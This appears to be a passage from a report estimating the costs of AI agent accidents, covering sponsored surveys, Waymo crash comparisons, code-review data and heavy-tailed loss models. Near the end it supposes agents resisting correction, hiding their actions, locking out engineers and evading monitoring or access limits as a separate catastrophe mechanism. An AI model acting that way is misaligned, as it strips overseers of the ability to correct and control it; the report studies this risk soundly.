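Surveys can capture losses that never led to a lawsuit. Two surveys published in 2026 asked companies about AI incidents, and each had a sponsor that sells protection against them.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes guidance on computer security, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 for *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). Token Security, which sells software for managing the access rights of AI agents and other programs, commissioned the report. In the survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. Of those, 61% reported exposed data, 43% disrupted operations and 35% financial loss, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. About 95 respondents, or 23% of the whole sample, therefore reported a financial loss. These percentages don't show the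 size of the losses, so they can't be used to calculate an average cost.

No respondent reported an incident without material business impact. A count of every agent error would have included many trivial ones, so respondents probably reported only the incidents serious enough to remember. They also can't report incidents they don't know about. Although 68% were highly confident that they could see which agents their organisation was running, 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year.

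WitnessAI, which sells AI security software, asked about the cost of AI incidents in its *2026 Enterprise AI Risk Survey* (2026). The respondents were 300 senior staff (200 vice presidents of various ranks and 100 top executives) at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Lagonsin (2026) reports the main results in *AI security incidents cost large firms millions, study finds*. In the past year, 86% had investigated at least one security or operational incident related to AI. Some 21% put the cost of their single most significant AI security incident at $1 million or more. For all of the year's incidents, 43% put the cost at $2 million or more, including 17% who put it between $10 million and $24.9 million.

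These answers imply a very high average cost of $2.2 million per organisation per year, counting the 17% at $10 million each, the other 26% at $2 million and everyone else at zero. More than three quarters of that average comes from the 17%, or about 51 people, so it is too high if they overestimated.

Many respondents may have been guessing. At least 22% must have put their yearly cost at $2 million or more and their worst incident below $1 million. That is possible only if each of their organisations had three or more incidents, and adding up the cost of several incidents is harder than estimating one. Only 46% of respondents said that their chief financial officer actively models AI risk and returns, so many probably had no internal estimate to consult.

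A security company that sponsors a survey benefits from alarming figures. It can distort the results without falsifying any answers, by asking broad questions, surveying people who deal with incidents for a living and publicising the highest percentages. The respondents in the alliance's survey worked in IT and security, so they may also have known more about their firms' incidents than other staff did.

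People forget small accidents, so their answers make the count too low and the average cost too high. They also tend to remember serious events as more recent than they were, so they may include an incident from 18 months ago when asked about the past year. Asking about the worst incident makes averages even less reliable, because the worst of many losses is a poor guide to a typical one.

Neither survey separates accidents from attacks. An "AI incident" with exposed data could be a criminal tricking an agent into leaking customer records or an agent emailing those records to the wrong person, and only the second is a routine accident. WitnessAI's question about investigations also combined security incidents with operational ones. Subtracting a fixed share to remove attacks would be another guess, since a single firm may have suffered both.

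The surveys make it plausible that many large organisations have lost substantial sums through AI incidents, but they don't show the average cost of an accident. A yearly loss of $2 million could come from two accidents at $1 million each or from 2,000 at $1,000 each. A more useful survey would ask firms to list each accident in their records with its cause, the hours spent on it and the money paid.

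### Putting a value on deaths and injuries

To include deaths in a dollar total, economists use the value of a statistical life. This is the sum people would pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 for a measure that lowers their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists often infer such sums from choices people already make, such as the extra pay they accept for a more dangerous job.

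The $14.2 million is the US Department of Transportation's figure for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. It comes from the version of the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) that took effect in March 2026. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it in line with prices and real incomes. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* also calls for comparable values for preventing injuries. If an analyst valued a serious injury at a tenth of a death, each one would add $1.42 million to the estimated cost of an accident.

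The main objection is that what people would pay for safety depends on what they can afford. A poor person may offer less than a rich person for the same cut in risk, but that doesn't make the poor person's life worth less. The department mostly avoids this problem by applying one value to everyone, but it remains when analysts compare countries or years with different incomes.

Officials also disagree about whether one value should cover all ages. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission set the value for children at twice that for adults, or up to about $26 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The commission withdrew the policy in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it quoted the economist Kip Viscusi, who had told the commission there was "no sound rationale" for its approach.

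People who object to expressing a life in money can list deaths separately, which is often clearer, but anyone who then divides a budget between preventing deaths and preventing deleted files is still trading one against the other. Leaving deaths out would be worse, because it would value them at zero. An analyst who uses the value of a statistical life should use it in place of any court award for the same death, because adding the two would count part of the loss twice.

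A very small number of deaths can make up most of the total cost. Valued at $14.2 million, one death adds as much to the total as 14,200 accidents that cost $1,000 each. An analyst could therefore study a few thousand accidents, find no deaths, and miss half of the expected loss.

### At least $1,000 per accident

From here on, the running example counts an accident only if it costs at least $1,000. This threshold is invented, but an ordinary mishap could reach it. Suppose an agent deletes a shared folder. An engineer at $100 an hour spends six hours restoring it, and five colleagues at $40 an hour each lose two hours of work. The repair costs $600 and the downtime $400, for a total of $1,000, none of which would appear in a public record.

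The threshold excludes losses as small as the Air Canada award and the eggs. Firms seldom record such losses, so any estimate of their number would be mostly guesswork, but their total could still be significant. If another 10 million of the billion tasks each ended in a $20 loss, those losses would add $200 million a year.

The accident rate of 1 in 1,000 tasks now refers only to losses of $1,000 or more. One million such accidents a year cost at least $1 billion. Given sampling uncertainty in the accident rate, this minimum could be between about $500 million and $1.8 billion.

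The example first assumed an average of $100 per accident, so the total cost of accidents and the expected loss from a catastrophe were both $100 million. Under the new threshold, every counted accident costs at least $1,000 and some cost far more, so the true average must be above $1,000. Accidents therefore cost at least ten times as much as first assumed, although the agents haven't changed.

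## Subtracting the accidents human workers would have caused

The total of at least $1 billion counts every accident that agents cause, but people make mistakes at work too. When a firm gives an agent the invoices that a clerk used to pay, it takes on the agent's wrong payments and gets rid of the clerk's. If the clerk's mistakes cost $50,000 a year and the agent's cost $30,000, the gross accident cost is $30,000, although the firm's losses have fallen by $20,000. The net accident cost captures this change:

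**net accident cost = cost of agents' accidents − cost of the accidents people would have caused doing the same work**

The net figure here is minus $20,000. The gross figure is useful to a developer because it shows how much money better safeguards could save. But it overstates how much agents add to the losses a firm or an economy would have had without them.

To estimate the net cost, an analyst compares how often people and agents make errors on comparable tasks and how much those errors cost. The analyst also adds the cost of checking the agents' work and accounts for agents doing more work than people did.

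### Matching the work

A comparison can go wrong if agents and people do different tasks. Suppose people make 1 costly error per 1,000 easy tasks and 5 per 1,000 hard ones, and three quarters of the work is easy. Their average is 2 per 1,000. If the firm gives agents only the easy tasks and they make 1.5 errors per 1,000, they make 50% more errors than people would have made on those tasks, even though their error rate is below the human average.

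The cleanest comparison is to assign similar tasks to people and agents at random and have reviewers check the results without knowing who did the work. Costly errors are rare, so this takes a large sample. A firm would need about 23,500 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1 and 2 errors per 1,000.

### Driving

Driverless cars are an unusually well-measured case of software replacing people, although they are not agents in the sense used here. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared human drivers with Waymo's driverless taxis. The study is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation.

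Their main difficulty was that automated-car operators and human drivers report different kinds of crashes. From 2021 to 2024, a federal order required operators of automated cars to report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage. Human drivers usually have to report only injuries or damage above about $1,000, and more than half of all crashes are never reported to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each automated-car crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They counted doubtful crashes as reportable, which made the comparison less favorable to Waymo.

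That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same cities and years had 4.06 per million, excluding motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The result depends heavily on the filtering. Before filtering, the sample had 372 driverless Waymo crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles. Comparing that with the human police-reported rate would have made Waymo appear to crash over 80% more often than people. It is easy to make the same mistake with office agents, because software can log everything an agent does, while a clerk's slips mostly go unrecorded.

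*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million automated miles, close to the rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. This match is unreliable because the incidents include near misses and come from several places, while the automated miles come only from California.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it releases the identifying numbers of the crashes it counted so that others can check them.

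The two estimates for injury crashes are almost identical as percentages but differ widely in absolute terms:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 1.49 | 0.28 | 1.21 |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 3.77 | 0.67 | 3.10 |

Waymo's human benchmark is higher partly because it includes an allowance for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the streets where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also counts minor injuries in its own cars' record that Teoh and colleagues would have filtered out. The periods and cities differ as well. Net accident cost depends on the absolute difference between the human and Waymo crash rates, so an analyst who used Waymo's figures would credit the cars with preventing about two and a half times as many injury crashes per mile as one who used Teoh and colleagues' figures.

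Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't rely on police reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) ("ADS" stands for automated driving system) reports that a 2024 comparison of claims by people outside the insured car also found substantial reductions. The comparison's human benchmark accounted for differences between postcodes.

Waymo's rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Nearly half of its cars in reportable crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It is a fair baseline if the taxis replace average drivers, but they would prevent fewer accidents if they mostly replaced careful ones.

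An analyst can compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers because its cars do one narrow job, the company logs the miles, crashes are hard to miss, and governments already collect crash and mileage data for people. Office agents are harder to compare with human workers. The same agent may draft contracts and reconcile accounts, and no unit of work covers both. A wrong figure can sit unnoticed in a spreadsheet for months, and few firms know how often their staff made the same errors. Even for a narrow job, the comparison requires published data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish their mileage.

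### Software

Software companies record every change to their code, which makes programming one of the easier kinds of office work to study. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows an unnamed company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, changes per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and the company labelled about 90% of all changes as AI-written.

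The researchers used reverts as a rough sign of error. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it caused a problem. The share of changes that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly. Compared with the same developers' earlier work, reverts per developer had grown 1.4-fold and total changes per developer 1.8-fold. If the average revert cost as much as before, the company had about 40% more losses of this kind for 80% more output.

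But a flat revert rate could hide more serious errors, because developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than output as a whole. These fixes may have repaired old faults or new ones made by AI, and He and colleagues could not tell which. They found that in the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were about as likely to follow it with a new feature as with a bug fix, which is some evidence against a large increase in new faults.

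Somebody also has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and people were looking less closely. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Counting reverts also doesn't measure how much harm the faults did, since one revert may undo a misspelt label and another a change that stopped customers from paying.

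He and colleagues reasonably interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out quality costs. The study compares developers before and after they adopted AI tools, so it measures people and software working together, at a company with generous budgets and many new projects. It gives little support for assuming that an agent working alone would do as well.

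### The cost of checking

An agent may make few costly errors only because people catch its other errors before they do harm. If this checking takes more time than supervisors used to spend checking human work, an analyst should count the extra time as a cost of using the agent.

At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. This elapsed time includes waiting, so it doesn't show how many hours reviewers worked.

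Other evidence on checking is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people were typically less likely to review AI-written changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

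A firm can also save money by checking less, as this company did when it let AI tools take over much of the reviewing. Its checking cost per change may fall while more errors go unnoticed, and both effects make the agent look cheaper than it is. The accident rate and the checking cost therefore have to come from the same supervision arrangement. An estimate should not combine the accident rate of a closely supervised agent with the cost of light supervision.

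If people earning $40 an hour spend one minute checking each of the running example's 1 billion tasks, the checking costs about $667 million a year. If people would have done 400 million of those tasks without agents, and supervisors would have spent a minute checking each, the extra cost is $400 million. Failed attempts add to the cost, because reviewers who reject half of an agent's attempts do two checks for every usable result.

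### More work, more accidents

Agents are cheap and fast, so firms use them for work that nobody did before. Total accidents can rise as a result, even while the accident rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that self-driving vehicles in the United States had 9.4 incidents involving injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. The distance they drove grew about 3.3-fold, so total incidents nearly doubled. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation, and some of the fall in the rate may come from a June 2025 rule change that exempted many minor crashes from federal reporting.

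Whether those miles increased total crashes depends on how many of them people would otherwise have driven. Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could reduce or reverse their safety benefit by adding traffic. At the crash rates they measured, Waymo would have to drive more than about 3.2 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced to increase total crashes. For any task, agents increase total accidents if they do more than X times the human work they replace, where X is the human accident rate divided by the agents' rate.

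In the running example, which uses invented numbers, that limit is twice as much work, because agents have 1 accident per 1,000 tasks and people would have had 2. Agents exceed the limit because they do 1 billion tasks, 2.5 times the 400 million that people would have done.

| | Tasks | Accidents per 1,000 tasks | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, if there were no agents | 400 million | 2 | 800,000 |
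| Agents, on those same tasks | 400 million | 1 | 400,000 |
| Agents, on extra tasks | 600 million | 1 | 600,000 |

Agents prevent 400,000 accidents a year on the work they take over and cause 600,000 on the extra work. That is a net increase of 200,000 accidents a year, even though agents err half as often as people. If accidents by people and by agents cost the same on average, the net accident cost is at least $200 million, compared with a gross cost of at least $1 billion. The minute of checking described above would add $400 million, which is listed separately because firms can choose how much to check.

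A positive net accident cost does not show that the economy would be better off without agents, because it leaves out the benefits of the extra 600 million tasks. If each task were worth $1 more than it cost to perform, before counting accidents, the total gain would be $600 million.

The net figure is also much less certain than either of the numbers behind it. If people caused 2.5 accidents per 1,000 tasks instead of 2, their total would be 1 million and the net figure would be zero. The net cost would also be zero if the average human accident cost 25% more than the average agent accident. The sample of 10,000 agent tasks put the agents' total between about 500,000 and 1.8 million, so the net figure could be anywhere from about 300,000 fewer accidents to 1 million more. An analyst with only a rough guess at the human error rate can't say with confidence whether agents increase or reduce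 accidents.

### Errors of a different kind

Some people would object to the subtraction because human errors and agent errors may not be interchangeable. Driving data partly support this objection. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. A single average hides such differences. If agents rarely mistype a number but sometimes delete a database, the analyst should estimate the frequency and harm of each kind of error separately before adding them up.

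Agents can also repeat one error across many users. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of firms at once, whereas a clerk who misunderstands a tax rule gets one firm's accounts wrong. This doesn't make the subtraction wrong on average, because repeated losses add up like separate ones. A developer may also be able to correct a repeated error for everyone with a single update. But repetition makes a short record misleading, because a firm that samples its agents' work in a good year may find few errors and miss a flaw that appears the next year.

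Because an agent works faster than a person, it can do more damage before anyone notices a mistake. Suppose a clerk and an agent both apply the wrong exchange rate, and a manager discovers it at the end of the day. By then the clerk has made 50 wrong payments and the agent 5,000. An analyst can account for this by counting all 5,000 losses, but would underestimate the harm by assuming that an agent's mistake does no more damage than a clerk's.

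The objection about liability concerns who pays. Employers usually have to compensate customers for their employees' mistakes, and the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's mistake in much the same way. Responsibility is harder to settle when one company deploys the agent, another built it and a third supplied the model, because each can blame the others. An accident does the same damage whether or not the victim is compensated, so the net accident cost doesn't change at first. It may grow later, because companies that don't pay for their agents' accidents have less reason to prevent them. An employee may be careful for fear of being fired, but an agent has no job to lose, so any such pressure has to fall on the companies behind it.

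## How rare large losses change the total

In the running example, agents cause 1 million accidents a year and each costs at least $1,000, so the total is at least $1 billion a year. The actual total depends on the average cost, which a single very large loss can raise substantially. If 999 accidents cost $1,000 each and one costs $10 million, the average is about $11,000.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large losses are common enough to make up much of the total. One computer failure can cost thousands of times as much as a typical one, so an average from 1,000 records may be badly wrong. By contrast, measuring 1,000 people gives a reliable average height, because nobody is 100 times as tall as the average person.

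### The Pareto distribution

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss is greater than some amount x is:

**P(loss greater than x) = (m / x)^a**

Here m is the smallest possible loss and a is the tail index, which sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Suppose m is $1,000. If a is 2, one accident in 100 costs more than $10,000 and one in 10,000 costs more than $100,000. If a is 1.1, about one in 13 costs more than $10,000 and about one in 160 costs more than $100,000.

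When a is greater than 1, the average loss is:

**average loss = a × m / (a − 1)**

When a is 1 or less, the average is infinite. If we group losses into bands of $1,000 to $10,000, $10,000 to $100,000, and so on, losses in each band are ten times as large as those in the band below. If a is 2, they are 100 times rarer, so each band adds a tenth as much to the total as the one below it. If a is 1.1, each band adds 79% as much. If a is 1, every band adds the same amount, and because the bands never end, the sum has no limit.

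The table applies this to the running example's 1 million accidents a year. All the tail indices are invented.

| Tail index | Median accident | Average accident | Expected annual total | Losses above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,414 | $2,000 | $2 billion | Once in a million years |
| 1.5 | $1,587 | $3,000 | $3 billion | Once in 1,000 years |
| 1.1 | $1,878 | $11,000 | $11 billion | Once in 4 years |
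| 1.05 | $1,935 | $21,000 | $21 billion | Once in 2 years |
| 1 | $2,000 | Infinite | Infinite | Once a year |

With a tail index of 1.1, half of the $11 billion comes from about 500 accidents a year that each cost more than $1 million. A quarter of the total comes from accidents that each cost more than $1 billion, which happen about once every four years.

The median accident hardly changes from row to row, so a manager can learn almost nothing about the total from the cost of a normal accident. The total also depends more on the tail index here than on the accident count. Lowering the tail index from 2 to 1.1 multiplies the total by 5.5, while sampling error left the count between about 500,000 and 1.8 million, a factor of less than four.

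### Why a typical year costs less than the average

With a tail index of 1.1, about 78% of years contain no loss above $1 billion. Total losses in those years average $8.2 billion, a quarter below the true average of $11 billion across all years. Even three years of complete records would have a 47% chance of containing no such loss.

Averages from smaller sets of records fall further below the true average. A firm with 1,000 accidents on file has a 61% chance that none of them cost more than $1 million. In that case its average will be around $5,500, half the true figure. The reviewers who found 10 accidents in a sample of 10,000 tasks would have a 94% chance of seeing no accident above $100,000, and would then calculate an average of about $4,100.

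The few sets of records that contain an exceptional loss overstate the average. A firm that suffers a $50 million accident among its first 1,000 will calculate an average above $50,000. These errors cancel out across all firms, but each firm sees only its own records, and most firms calculate an average that is too low. Analysts who discard the largest loss as an outlier make this underestimation worse.

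### Fitting a tail to real losses

Few real losses follow a Pareto curve all the way down, since small losses have many unrelated causes. Statisticians therefore choose a threshold and fit a curve only to the losses above it. They usually use the generalized Pareto distribution, which describes the excess, or the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold:

**P(excess greater than y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)**

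β sets the scale and ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets the heaviness of the tail. When ξ is positive, the tail index a equals 1/ξ. The justification is a theorem from the 1970s, which proves that for a wide range of distributions the excesses come closer and closer to this curve as the threshold rises.

*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) uses "tail index" for ξ, so a higher number there means a heavier tail, the opposite of what it means in this report. An analyst who copied a value of 1.5 from such a paper into the Pareto formula would calculate an average loss of three times the minimum, when the correct average is infinite.

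The Hill estimator is a quicker way to find the tail index. The analyst takes a group of the largest losses, divides each by the largest loss outside that group, averages the natural logarithms of the ratios, and divides 1 by that average. Suppose a firm's four largest losses are $10 million, $5 million, $2 million and $1 million. Dividing the first three by the fourth gives ratios of 10, 5 and 2. Their logarithms average 1.535, so the estimated tail index is 1 ÷ 1.535, or about 0.65.

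Three losses are far too few for a serious estimate. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) suggest using roughly the top 1% to 5% of the data. They also recommend plotting the estimate for many thresholds and looking for a range where it stays stable, though some datasets have no such range. A threshold that is too low lets ordinary losses distort the result, and one that is too high leaves too little data.

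The margin of error is large even with a good threshold. If 100 losses above it give an estimate of 1.1, the true tail index could easily be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.3. In the running example, the average cost per accident would be $4,300 at an index of 1.3 and infinite at 0.9. To establish that the index is above 1, the analyst would need about 460 losses above the threshold. If those are the top 5%, that requires more than 9,000 losses in total, each with a known cost.

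### Evidence from cyber and operational losses

Losses from computer failures and from mistakes inside companies are the nearest substitutes for losses from agent accidents. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a database of more than 132,000 cyber events from 2008 to 2020, compiled by the company Advisen from news media, regulators and other sources. Only 3,792 events, or about 3%, had both a recorded loss amount and the company details the researchers needed.

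Although many cyber events are attacks, the database also has separate categories for errors:

| Type of event | Losses | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT processing errors | 39 | $86.4 million | $2.6 million |
| IT configuration and implementation errors | 57 | $18.8 million | $0.82 million |
| Unintentional disclosure of data | 175 | $1.5 million | $0.12 million |
| Malicious data breaches | 719 | $24.9 million | $0.53 million |

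The average processing error cost 33 times the median one. In the running example with a tail index of 1.1, the average is only about six times the median. Malavasi and colleagues calculated Hill estimates at many thresholds and found that the typical tail index was below 0.5, which would mean an infinite average. They could not statistically distinguish a single model for all event types from a separate model for each, so their data do not support assuming that errors have a lighter tail than attacks.

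The researchers' figures for errors rest on very little data. The top 5% of 39 processing errors is two events. For the 57 configuration errors, they used every loss, because a test did not reject the generalized Pareto curve even without a threshold. With so few losses, such a test would often miss a poor fit.

Other studies have found somewhat higher tail indices. Chen and Wang cite two that put the index for cyber losses at 0.6 to 0.7. They also cite a 2004 analysis of operational losses at banks, such as those from fraud and failed processes, which found indices from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six of the eight were below 1, but chance could easily explain four of those. Chen and Wang chose their examples to show where infinite averages might occur, so the examples aren't representative of all risks. They note that a standard document for Swiss insurers uses default indices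 between 1 and 2 for most major damage losses.

Public records probably make tails look heavier than they are, because journalists and regulators are more likely to hear of large losses. Suppose a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to be recorded. A true tail index of 1.1 would then appear as 0.8, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the average loss is infinite.

Chen and Wang argue that models with an infinite average loss often fit the data better than the alternatives, even though the world's money is finite, and that imposing a maximum loss can give varying or misleading results. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can ever be certain that real data come from a distribution with an infinite average. In practice, an index below 1 means that the average recorded loss will keep climbing as more data arrive, and that a decision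 rule based on expected loss needs either a cap on losses or a different rule in its place.

In the running example, the total then depends heavily on the cap. If the tail index is 0.7 and any loss above $50 billion is counted as $50 billion, the 1 million accidents would cost $678 billion a year. With a cap of $1 trillion, they would cost $1.7 trillion a year. The same assumptions imply about four accidents above $50 billion every year, and nothing like that has happened.

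The mistake is applying a tail index from large reported losses to every accident above $1,000. If only 100 accidents a year cost more than $1 million, and the index of 0.7 applies only to those, they would cost about $8.3 billion a year with the $50 billion cap. An analyst who borrows a tail index from cyber insurance also needs to know the loss size at which the tail begins and how many agent accidents exceed that size.

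### No tail index for agents yet

There appears to be no published estimate of the tail index for AI agents' losses. Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail of these losses is thickening, but they give no figure. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out that insurers have no closed claims involving agents. Their paper bases its loss sizes on scenarios and 31 public cases, some of which predate AI agents.

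Their simulation calculates average severity with the formula for a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve whose average is always finite. Their main theorem also assumes a maximum loss. These choices are reasonable for their purpose, comparing ways to price insurance, but they rule out an infinite average by assumption. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), another simulation, multiplies losses by 12 once an accident passes a set level of seriousness. That multiplier stayed fixed in the tests that varied other assumptions.

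The running example also counts each loss separately, so a faulty model update that costs a million firms $1,000 each would appear as a million small accidents. This would raise the number of accidents that year but leave the tail index unchanged. Xu and colleagues deal with this problem by modelling shared failures separately from individual ones. They show that adding more customers does not remove the risk of a shared failure, because it affects all of them at once.

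Severity scores in incident databases might seem to make up for the lack of data. The MIT tracker scores each incident from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, with separate scores for direct, indirect and inferred harm. For direct financial harm, Giudici and colleagues count 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents at level 1 and only 10 at level 5. This distribution looks heavy-tailed, with many small losses and few large ones.

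But these scores only rank incidents and don't measure how much worse a 5 is than a 4. Suppose 100 incidents score 4 or more and 10 of those score 5. If level 5 begins at ten times the loss where level 4 begins, the tail index is 1. If it begins at about three times that loss, the index is 2, and if it begins at 100 times, the index is 0.5. The top score also covers everything from the smallest level 5 loss to the largest imaginable one, which is the range a tail index has to describe.

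Giudici and colleagues accept this limit and instead measure how unevenly the incidents are spread across the five positive severity levels, combining the direct, indirect and inferred scores. Environmental harm is the most concentrated of the ten kinds, followed by infrastructure, property and physical harm. Environmental harm also has the lowest direct severity of the ten on their other measure, so its concentration mostly reflects how many incidents did little or no environmental harm, not a few disasters that dominate the record. The researchers warn that a high concentration value does not mean greater severity. Their results may help people decide which categories to examine, but they can't show whether a few incidents account for most of the money lost.

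### Whether a catastrophe is a very large accident

If analysts had a tail index for agent accidents, they could estimate the probability of losses far larger than any on record. This would help estimate the risk of catastrophic misalignment only if such a catastrophe would be an extreme case of the process that causes routine accidents, rather than the result of a separate one.

The Pareto curve has the same shape at every scale. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) explains that this suggests one mechanism behind events of all sizes. Some researchers have used this idea to explain why large earthquakes are so hard to forecast, since they would begin like small ones. Agents' accidents could work similarly. The same mistaken command might delete a folder, a database or every database the agent can reach, depending on its permissions.

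In the running example, the annual chance of an accident above $1 trillion is 1 in 8,000 if the tail index is 1.1, and one in a trillion if it is 2. Even estimating the index from 100 tail losses would leave a range of 0.9 to 1.3, which puts the chance anywhere from about 1 in 130 to 1 in 500,000. So even if the single-process view is correct, it would not yet produce a usable probability.

Extending a curve of past losses also assumes that future events will be larger versions of past ones. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn against inferring future risks only from past experience, which they call the Lucretius problem. They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An extended curve allows for larger losses than any so far, but it is based only on disasters that have happened.

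*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a model in which ordinary records contain no information about the catastrophe. The model has one control variable, such as the computing power used for training or an AI system's degree of autonomy. The system stays in a safe state with zero loss until this variable passes a critical value. The safe state then disappears, and the system jumps to a very different state in which losses can be enormous.

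Suppose that agents begin to resist correction only once they can work for 100 hours without supervision. If today's agents manage 50 hours, their records will include deleted files and wrong payments but no losses from resistance. Fitting a curve to those losses would not reveal the threshold. Perrier concludes that the chance of an extreme loss is essentially the chance that the control variable (here, how long agents can work unsupervised) crosses its critical value, so it would be better to monitor that variable and keep it well below the threshold.

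Perrier also argues that losses beyond the threshold have a Pareto-like tail, but the theorem assumes that the largest losses occur just past the threshold. This assumption fails in the paper's main example, a type of sudden change called a fold. There, the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so the largest losses occur furthest from it, and the tail is Pareto-like only if the control variable itself has a heavy tail. The paper contains no data and does not establish which variable matters or where the threshold lies. It explains why extrapolation could fail but gives no probability to use instead.

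In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), the physicist Didier Sornette used the term "dragon-kings" for events even more extreme than a heavy-tailed curve would predict. "King" refers to royal fortunes, which can lie far above the curve that fits everyone else's wealth, and "dragon" refers to an unusual origin. According to *Dragon-kings* (2012), these events come from amplifying mechanisms that may not be fully active in smaller ones. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) lists stock market crashes as an example. In a crash, falling prices can make investors sell, which pushes prices down further.

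Misalignment could provide such a mechanism for agents. Most accidents stop growing when somebody notices them and stops the agent. An agent that hid its actions or locked out the engineers, as in the power grid example, would remove that limit. This is a good reason to suspect a separate process, because an agent that merely misread an instruction would have no motive to resist correction.

If a catastrophe would be a dragon-king, an extreme event produced by a different mechanism from smaller ones, extending the curve for routine accidents would underestimate its probability. Such a catastrophe might also give more warning. *Statistical Outliers and Dragon-Kings as Bose-Condensed Droplets* (2012) argues that a special mechanism may have its own precursors. For agents, these might include attempts to evade monitoring or get around access limits.

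Dragon-kings are hard to confirm. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) reports that researchers struggle to tell them from ordinary large events and still disagree about whether any exist among earthquakes. Sornette himself found no single method for diagnosing them. The tests can also only identify outliers among past events, and there has been no misalignment catastrophe.

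Catastrophe from a separate process could also be less likely than the accident curve implies. If agents never develop lasting goals of their own, or if people shut them down after early warnings, its probability could be close to zero even if ordinary accidents have a very heavy tail. The safest course is to use the accident curve only for errors, including enormous ones, and to estimate the probability of catastrophic misalignment from other evidence.

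### A total of $2 billion or $11 billion

The running example therefore uses two accident totals, $2 billion for a tail index of 2 and $11 billion for a tail index of 1.1. About an eighth of the larger total comes from errors that would each cost more than $1 trillion. An analyst who doubts that an error could cost that much can count each of these errors as $1 trillion, which lowers the total to $9.7 billion.

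The net accident cost is even more sensitive to the tail, because human accidents have one too. Agents cause 1 million accidents a year in the example, and people would have caused 800,000:

| Tail index for agents | Tail index for people | Net accident cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | $0.4 billion |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | $2.2 billion |
| 1.1 | 2 | $9.4 billion |
| 2 | 1.1 | −$6.8 billion |

Agents' speed and their reliance on a few shared models are reasons to expect their losses to have a heavier tail than people's. But many of the bank losses in the 2004 analysis had a tail index below 1, and they date from long before companies used AI agents. Without estimates for people and agents doing the same work, an analyst can't tell which row of the table is most accurate, or whether agents add to the total cost of accidents.

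## What insurers price, limit and refuse

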